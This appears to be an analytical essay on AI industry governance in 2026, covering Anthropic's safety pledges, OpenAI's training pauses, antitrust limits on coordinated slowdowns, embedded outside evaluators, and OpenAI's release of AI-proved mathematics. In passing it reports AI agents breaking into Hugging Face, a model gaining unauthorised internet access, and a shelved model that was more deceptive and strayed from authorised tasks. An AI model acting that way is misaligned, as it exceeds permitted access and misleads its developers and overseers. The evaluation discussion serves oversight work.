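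Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories included safety researchers, AI ethicists and people who want AI built as fast as possible. They also included Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for work on AI, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AI's main scientific society. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Many of the best-known signatories have no expertise in AI safety, and a few, such as xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, have run competing companies. The breadth of the list shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but it does not amount to scientific consensus about its models.

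The Center for AI Safety charged that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped its commitment to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. The second charge is accurate. The signatories said Anthropic had weakened its pledges "quietly". That is an unfair description of the February revision, which the company announced and explained at length, but it fits the earlier changes better.

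Anthropic had already answered the second charge in February with its argument about careful companies falling behind. That argument may be true, but it would justify almost any decision to keep up with competitors, and outsiders cannot test it.

The signatories asked the public to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power but did not ask the company for anything specific, such as restoring the pledge. They cleverly targeted its reputation while investors were deciding what it was worth. The appeal does not seem to have harmed Anthropic much. Ten days later, Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described it as a $1 trillion company that was losing the allies who had helped to build it. If those allies include researchers it wants to hire, losing them may do more harm, though this would take some time to affect a share price.

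According to *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026), critics expect public ownership to test the company's promise to put safety before profit. In the model, shareholders increase the pressure to pursue *G*. They may also increase *L*, since a serious accident would now cause an immediate and very public fall in the company's value.

### OpenAI holds back

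In 2026, OpenAI stopped on its own three times in about six weeks, which it would have had no reason to do if companies always behaved as the table predicts.

On 18 August, four weeks after disclosing the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that it now trains such models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

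Third, OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a 28 September Reuters report citing *The Wall Street Journal*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Journal*, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

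OpenAI did change what it trained and released, but outside criticism was at most a minor cause. In September, the immediate reasons were an incident and test results inside the company. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to act, since few businesses want to buy an agent that deceives them or ignores their instructions, and a second break-in at another company could have led to lawsuits and new laws.

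Critics may have made those consequences seem more likely. After the outside scrutiny of the July incident, OpenAI had reason to expect at least as much after another failure, which would increase both *p* and *L* in the model. The August pause is the most likely of the three to have been partly a response to outside pressure, because it came so soon after the disclosure, though the breach alone would have given any sensible company enough reason to pause.

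The companies also had little to gain from going ahead. The pauses lasted about two weeks each, and OpenAI had a replacement for the shelved model within roughly a month. None of these cases resembles the multi-year pause that Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old policy might require. They suggest that companies will hold back a faulty product for a while without any agreement, but they are little evidence of whether a company would give up its competitive position.

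### The antitrust obstacle

In the table, both companies would be better off if they could agree to wait. But American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and a joint decision to delay better products could look much like one.

On 18 September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, they alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement to slow AI development by publicly supporting a slowdown. Their case is difficult because courts normally require evidence of an actual agreement, and executives may say similar things in public without having made one. The law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government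 for regulation, even if the regulation would reduce competition.

An explicit pact to pause would be much riskier under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an American engineering society's rule that stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was too unsafe to allow. AI companies could argue that a pause concerns safety standards, not prices, but the risk would be large because plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can recover three times their losses.

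Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let the companies discuss safety. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, since companies can already share safety research and report incidents to one another with fairly little legal risk, but need more legal protection to agree on limits to their next models' capabilities.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may do together. Guidance could reassure a company about sharing test results, though it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. An exemption would offer more protection, but the largest companies could abuse it to hold back smaller competitors. If Congress set a limit for every developer, companies would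 not need to agree among themselves, and one that complied would not have to worry that its American competitors were going ahead.

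## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic wrote its own policy on when to pause and judged its own compliance. OpenAI also does most of its own safety testing. Both companies let outside evaluators check some of this work, and in September 2026 both offered to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The evaluators welcomed the offer, but they and the companies soon disagreed about what evaluators could publish.

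### How an evaluation works

METR, which advised Anthropic on its first safety policy, is probably the best-known evaluator. Others include Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, and SecureBio, which tests what models know about dangerous viruses. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, which runs roughly as follows:

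1. The company invites an evaluator, often shortly before it releases a model, and they agree on a question, such as whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.
2. The evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement and receives an early version of the model. For some tests the company also supplies a version without the usual safeguards, or lets the evaluator read the model's written reasoning.
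3. The evaluator runs its own tests. If the tests need more computing power than it has, it reviews the company's tests instead. Some of METR's projects have taken three weeks, and one took eleven.
4. The company reads the draft to check for errors and confidential information.
5. The company summarises the results in the document it publishes with the new model, and the evaluator may publish a longer account.

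OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators regardless of what they find, though some decline. METR can afford to decline payment because it has raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, as it announced in August 2026.

The fourth step gave OpenAI control over what evaluators could publish. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing anything and to keep confidential whatever they learned from an unreleased model. An evaluator that found a fault serious enough to stop a release would therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to tell the public.

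Outside evaluators cannot stop a release themselves. The clearest example OpenAI gives of their influence involves gpt-oss, its open-weight models. Before releasing them, OpenAI trained a model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a criminal might achieve, and it changed this experiment after evaluators recommended improvements. OpenAI does not say that the evaluators also influenced its decision to release the models.

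### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) published a review of that argument on 8 May, using unpublished material that Anthropic had shared for it and material METR had seen for an earlier review. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the earlier material as five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

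METR judged that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of the model, but the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. A more serious objection was that Anthropic had not accounted for the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do research on its own.

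METR still agreed that the risk was very low. By May it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed.

The review did not change the release, because Opus 4.6 was already on sale. METR expected Anthropic to revise its report, much as an author revises a paper after peer review. The criticism may have had a larger effect later. In August Anthropic let METR begin a long study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and in September Anthropic published its own figures. Both steps fit what METR had asked for. But by then many people in the industry were worried about self-improving AI, so Anthropic might have taken them anyway.

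A more basic weakness of reviewing a model around its release is that the review can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the breach of Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. To find such problems in time, evaluators have to be present while the company is training the model and using it internally.

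### The offer and the evaluators' conditions

Amodei made the first offer in the September essay that called for slower development, saying that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Altman promised "employee-like access" on 12 September.

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum replied with an open letter setting out its conditions. The coalition's members include METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), dozens of people signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The evaluators had some power because the companies wanted credible outsiders to vouch for them and few were available.

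OpenAI published its own principles four days later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wanted evaluators to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions. It also wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them, and the right to request redactions. The request for time was fairly ordinary (Buolamwini and Gebru had given the companies in *Gender Shades* about two months' notice), but redactions turned out to be much more contentious.

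### The dispute over publication

On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, these sources said that the companies had insisted on strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

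Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish. It kept the right to approve reports from new firms only, while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports and usually removed only confidential details. It said evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

Anthropic's reply is hard to reconcile with a METR review that came out a week later. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the text. METR had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced its new arrangements. Anthropic did not redact anything, and METR did not change its conclusions. But even an unused veto can make evaluators more cautious, because they know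 about it while writing.

The companies worried mainly that reports might reveal trade secrets and that evaluators might take what they learned inside one company to a competitor. Reuters' sources said the negotiators had discussed having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The companies' worries are reasonable. METR, for example, works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a few people there may soon know more about both companies' plans than almost anyone else.

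Another source, who knew about earlier dealings with the companies, told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can be the same information evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For example, competitors could use the rate at which a company's unreleased models are improving to see how far behind they are, and evaluators could use it to estimate how soon the models might become dangerous.

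### What the companies accepted

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators for a pilot programme. The Forum's main conditions compare with what the companies accepted as follows:

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
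|---|---|---|
| The same access as the company's own assessors | Nearly the same, for METR's team | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the project |
| Freedom to publish | No veto over METR's risk analysis, but a right to redact; approval of reports by new firms | No approval of whole reports, but a right to request redactions |
| Access to the board | Unclear | Transluce can take disputes to a board committee, which also gets its unredacted findings |
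| Protection from pressure and retaliation | Unclear | No redaction of Apollo's findings simply for being unfavourable; otherwise unclear |
| Independence from the company | METR took no payment for its long study; Accenture is paid | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves which of its staff take part |
| Several evaluators with different specialities | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |

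Anthropic came closer to meeting the conditions. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks, and could use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company could still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. Hugging Face was also in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

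OpenAI's pilots are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their developers' control. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work. He also passes on a report that Goodfire had turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion.

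Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. They can study a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use. They can also ask for more access, and will publish a list of their requests and any that OpenAI refuses. Transluce warns that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

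Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in training and testing, and Apollo Research thinks some of the worst risks arise from models a company has not released. The board committee will see Transluce's findings on such models, so the findings could still influence OpenAI, but the public will not know whether they did.

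Critics also objected to OpenAI's restrictions on Apollo's contact with its staff. Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Few employees are likely to approach an evaluator on those terms, especially after OpenAI dismissed a researcher who says he was told it was because of how he had communicated with METR.

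Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz was glad the pilots were happening at all, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run them, but thought they fell short of Altman's promise. They do seem to fall short, since an ordinary OpenAI researcher does not need permission to talk to colleagues.

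The evaluators got some of what they wanted. METR's older terms let Anthropic veto a whole review, but the newer ones let it only redact, which gave METR more freedom to publish. The evaluators' bargaining probably contributed to this change. Press coverage can't explain much of it, because Anthropic's talks had apparently moved on before Reuters published its story. But public alarm after the Hugging Face breach gave Anthropic another reason to concede. On 29 September, OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed the White House accord, which committed them to working with outside auditors or evaluators.

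Better access alone would not give evaluators any influence over what a company trains or releases. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

### The evidence METR could not publish

METR had started work at Anthropic before either chief executive made his offer. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR studied test scores, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

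METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers. Depending on the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that figure is uncertain too.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is commercial, but it also concerns safety if faster competitors would make the race more dangerous. METR was allowed to list the kinds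 of evidence it could not discuss. In an October 2025 review, METR had asked Anthropic to confirm several assumptions its assessment depended on, but could not publish the answers.

METR also reviewed the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic disagree about the threshold, and readers have to decide whose judgment to trust.

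*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this is not good enough. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies do not make claims precise enough for an auditor to find true or false. If evaluators have to rely on private judgement instead, the field cannot develop safety standards.

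METR's experience at Anthropic supports this argument. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. In most sciences, other experts would examine the data and debate it. Because this evidence is redacted, only the few researchers who have already tried to settle the question can keep working on it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

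Eight months before the companies made their offers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, had proposed a more formal system. They agree with the companies that much of the relevant information should stay confidential. Their model is financial auditing, in which accountants see a company's private records and publish only an opinion. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security and how it makes decisions about safety, and would tell readers how much confidence to place in the result. For this purpose they define four AI Assurance Levels:

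- **Level 1** corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI.
- **Level 2** requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the company. They want the leading companies to reach it soon.
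- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

METR's work at Anthropic seems to fall between the first two levels. OpenAI's pilots give evaluators a good deal of private information, but each covers only part of what the company does.

Brundage and colleagues expect private firms and non-profits to carry out the audits, but do not settle who should pay for them. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. Standard contracts would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before taking a job with a company they had audited. An official body would supervise them, like the one the United States created for accounting firms after Enron collapsed. Several co-authors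 work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that might carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the idea, but they also know the practical difficulties better than most.

The best evidence that payment affects auditors' findings comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo and three other economists published in 2013 on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported illegal readings as legal. For some factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging an AI model, so bias would probably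 be harder to detect in AI audits.

None of the evaluators of autumn 2026 worked under a system like Gujarat's. The companies chose them, and Anthropic pays Faculty, the Accenture subsidiary it named in September as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that this is not how it should work, according to Stan's account in The Next Web. METR and Transluce avoid the problem of fees, but they still need the companies' cooperation. If Anthropic stopped inviting METR in, METR would keep its funding but lose the access that gives its opinion much of its value.

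### Independence by permission

Academics had faced the same difficulty when they studied the 2020 US election with Meta. Seventeen outside academics took part, led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University. They accepted no money from the company, registered their methods in advance and had the final say over what went into the papers. Meta paid for the data collection, and only its employees could handle the raw records. The company could reject a proposed study on legal or privacy grounds, but it could not block a paper over its findings.

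The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who published an assessment in *Science* in July 2023. Wagner found the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the project as a model, calling the academics' freedom "independence by permission". The academics could ask only for data they knew about, and Meta's staff, who understood the company's systems far better, had little incentive to tell them what else there was.

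This mattered in a later dispute over a study that had compared Facebook's usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. In 2024, other researchers pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, around the time of the election. Those measures had changed the usual feed, so the comparison may have made Facebook's algorithm look better than it normally was.

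The evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic are better placed in some ways. Most of them have studied AI models for years, and Transluce can tell the public what OpenAI refused to show it. But they can easily miss something they do not know exists, and talking with staff is one of the best ways to prevent that. Von Arx told NPR that employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI closely controls those conversations. It will also decide how much access to give Transluce for a fuller assessment planned for early 2027, possibly after reading what Transluce wrote about its first assessment.

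## What mathematicians asked of OpenAI in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI also sought advice from mathematicians on how to publish results from one of its unreleased models, which had solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Nine mathematicians replied on 29 September with a public list of requests, and OpenAI published the results a week later. This makes it unusually easy to compare what the mathematicians requested with what the company did.

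### The advisory group

OpenAI began training the model on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September. It had also resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI gave few details of the other results, so many mathematicians could not tell whether the model had resolved the problem they were working on.

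On the same day, the nine announced the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Three of them, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, have won the Fields Medal. OpenAI had approached some of the nine about setting up an advisory board, but they agreed with the company to form an independent group instead and invited the others to join. The members are unpaid and have no say in any company's decisions.

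Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, traces the group's origin to OpenAI's response to a protest statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Criticism therefore had some effect, since it led OpenAI to ask for advice. An earlier statement, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, had offered recommendations to industry as well as to mathematicians in June. According to Hairer, AGMAI's members signed nothing that restricts what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

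AGMAI used an online form to ask mathematicians how OpenAI should release its results, and received more than 600 replies in about a week. It reports that a "clear plurality" supported its recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people with strong views were probably the most likely to reply, so this falls short of a consensus.

### What they asked for

In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI first asked AI labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use. This was its most demanding request. It then made recommendations for labs that continued this testing.

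Mathematicians expect the authors of a paper to understand the proof, to have checked it themselves and to answer questions about it at seminars. AI can now produce a proof that nobody understands, including the person who typed the prompt. Where a mathematician does understand the result, AGMAI wanted that person to follow the usual procedure of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. For all other results, it asked the lab to:

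- cite the papers that first introduced the ideas in a proof, even if the model found those ideas independently, and write the proof up as a normal, readable paper;
- put the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes, and not treat the release as marketing;
- publish the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result;
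- translate proofs into a language that a computer can check, as far as possible, and state clearly how much of each proof it has checked;
- explain how it chose the problems, and how many others of comparable difficulty its models had tried and failed to solve;
- pay for the work of understanding the results, with existing non-profit institutions deciding how to spend the money.

AGMAI also wanted labs to release significant results as soon as possible, and mathematicians to direct the work of understanding them.

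The request about failed attempts addresses the same problem that private testing created on Chatbot Arena. If a lab announces that its model solved 100 problems, readers learn little about the model unless they know whether it tried 200 problems or 20,000.

### 722 manuscripts on 372 problems

OpenAI released its results on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems, and Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) gives the same numbers. Other reports differ slightly. *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a *New York Times* article carried by The Straits Times, gives more than 350 findings, and *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) gives 377.

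Most of these figures are compatible. OpenAI often published several papers on one problem, so there are far more papers than problems. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 73 papers in theoretical computer science under 40 headings. "More than 350" is 372 rounded down. Pearl's 377 may come from dividing up the results differently, or may be a mistake. OpenAI's September figure of more than 100 dates from two weeks earlier.

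According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, as fully solved, and the model had solved special cases of another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it had results on about 9% of them and full solutions to about 6%. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. The two rates may describe different sets of problems, but the gap shows why AGMAI wanted to know about the failures.

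Even 6% is extraordinary for problems that experts had failed to solve. The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture, then still unproved, that every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Before that, mathematicians could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said a human would have won "an instant Fields Medal" for the result.

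OpenAI needed little human help or computing power for most of these results. Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians asked, so a person has to compare the two. Pearl reports that readers had raised this concern about the Navier–Stokes proof. AGMAI therefore asked labs to include a separate file that states the theorem, which makes the comparison easier.

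OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Within a day it withdrew three manuscripts because of errors, and by 10 October it had repaired 14 others. These 17 make up about 2% of the manuscripts. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics, though four days is very little time to read 722 papers.

### Which requests OpenAI granted

In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the release, the company wrote that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice. It followed the recommendations unevenly:

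| Request | OpenAI's response on 6 October | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Refused | Its model found another major proof on 18 October |
| Release results as soon as possible | Released them 15 days after announcing that they existed | Released the new proof after eight days |
| Cite earlier work and write readable papers | Partly; promised to do better | Asked outside experts to organise the work of understanding new results |
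| Use a repository that no lab controls | No; used its own GitHub repository while looking for alternatives | Used GitHub again |
| Give the prompts, reasoning, time and cost for each result | Prompts and reasoning for ten results; average computing time for the rest | Unclear |
| Have a computer check the proofs where possible | Complete Lean proofs for about 42% | Lean proofs for several major results |
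| Explain the choice of problems and count the failures | Gave the number of problems attempted | Unclear |
| Fund the work of understanding, through independent institutions | Promised to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes | Unclear who will distribute the money |

OpenAI's own interests are enough to explain some of this. The company had asked how to release the results, so it was presumably going to release them anyway. It had apparently already used Lean for its Navier–Stokes proof, and a Lean proof makes a result harder to dispute.

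The best evidence that AGMAI influenced OpenAI is that OpenAI published the number of problems attempted. AGMAI had asked for the number of failures, which companies seldom volunteer, and publishing the number of attempts made the model look less capable than the earlier rate of 45% had. This was probably a small constraint on what OpenAI published. The prompts are weaker evidence, because OpenAI supplied them for only ten results and could choose which ten.

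OpenAI openly rejected the first request. It wrote that it wanted to give scientists its best tools and was working to release the model, so it had to continue evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences. The company does have to test a model before selling it, and open problems are useful tests because a model cannot have memorised the answers. But it could learn a lot from a few dozen open problems, or from new ones that mathematicians had solved and kept private. Trying 4,000 also brought it a great deal of publicity, which it would have lost by stopping while its competitors were free to continue.

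### The release of 26 October

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* then reported three more discoveries. The model had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. It had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption computer scientists use to estimate how long certain problems must take to solve. It had proved that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, has a sound mathematical basis.

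This time OpenAI described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". It had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results. The shepherds advised a different release strategy for each field. OpenAI published the local smoothing proof as a paper and in Lean, and put the paper on the Exponential Time Hypothesis on GitHub. The physics group decided to write its own account of the result before anyone released the model's version.

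The physicists' plan is the closest OpenAI has come to what AGMAI wanted, because people who understand the result will explain it. But until they finish, other physicists know that a result exists and cannot read it, as was the case for mathematicians on 21 September.

AGMAI had also wanted the work of understanding to remain "organic and community led", but OpenAI picked the first shepherds. The company acknowledged that this "creates asymmetry of information". Pearl notes that the shepherds are often the scholars whose work the models built on, which makes them well qualified but also gives them a head start on everyone else in their field.

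OpenAI added that it did not seek academic credit for its models' discoveries. This is generous, but it weakens one of the main ways scientists discipline one another, withholding recognition from those who break the rules. Mathematicians cannot punish OpenAI by rejecting its papers, because it does not submit them to journals.

OpenAI kept supplying Lean proofs after October. On 24 November it published further results on multiplying matrices and on the Fourier transform, a method for breaking signals into frequencies. Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) and in a later article that the company had formalised the main claims of both sets of results.

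In *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, from 16 November, OpenAI also offers up to 200,000 researchers free access to ChatGPT. This partly addresses the complaint that scientists cannot use the models that companies test on scientists' problems. But the programme began as a pilot in July, before AGMAI existed, and it gives researchers the models OpenAI sells, not the ones it is still testing.

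### How mathematicians reacted

Within two days, the blog Proofs and Prompts began collecting signed reactions in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). The contributors volunteered, so they may not be typical, but their reactions differed widely.

Some mathematicians were full of admiration. Tim Santens had considered the result on the zeta function "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite technique, along with two papers that relied on it, in the solutions to two unrelated problems. He concluded that mathematicians should greatly broaden their idea of what they do, because retreating to whatever still seems uniquely human would leave them with less and less.

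Others were sad or disoriented. Xiaolei Wu saw that the list contained almost every major open problem in group theory, Wu's field. Nicholas Williams pointed out that mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, but felt that an era was ending for people who enjoy solving problems. Henry Bradford worried that talented young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the subject.

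Henry Wilton was angry that OpenAI had used up hundreds of open problems in a day, which he called "a tsunami that we have no time to prepare for". Open problems help mathematicians measure progress and give them long-term goals, and Wilton thought that if OpenAI had wanted to destroy the mathematical community, using them up would have been a great way to do it. He also complained that the papers varied wildly in quality and named no authors, and that OpenAI had not disclosed how it selected the problems or how often it failed.

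The last complaint was only partly right, because OpenAI had published the number of attempts. But a mathematician choosing a research topic would most like to know which kinds of problem the model failed on, and that cannot be worked out from a total.

### The case for publishing quickly

Wilton objects partly to the speed and size of the release, but AGMAI had asked for speed. After 21 September, a doctoral student might have spent months on a problem OpenAI had already solved. A slower release would have prolonged that uncertainty for everyone except OpenAI and the few people it chose to tell.

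Publication also lets other mathematicians use the results and find mistakes. Leech and colleagues found that a new preprint was already building on the zeta function result, and OpenAI withdrew the first three manuscripts within a day of publishing them.

The requests for prompt release and for careful papers partly conflict, because specialists would need months or years to prepare hundreds of well-written papers with complete citations. AGMAI answered that labs should do the best they can with their models at once and pay for mathematicians to do the rest later. This seems sensible if the labs do provide the money. OpenAI could also have released the papers over several weeks, starting with those it had checked in Lean, but mathematicians working on the remaining problems would have had to wait.

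### What a boycott could cost OpenAI

The most hostile response came from a group of mathematicians who had begun organising before the release. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) announced its foundation on 12 September. It asks members to promise publicly not to work for AI companies or publish AI-written text. They can also promise to avoid AI in their core mathematical work. By 21 October it had 1,008 members, 654 of whom had given up AI in their research, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). Anyone can join for free, so the numbers are a rough guide to support among working mathematicians.

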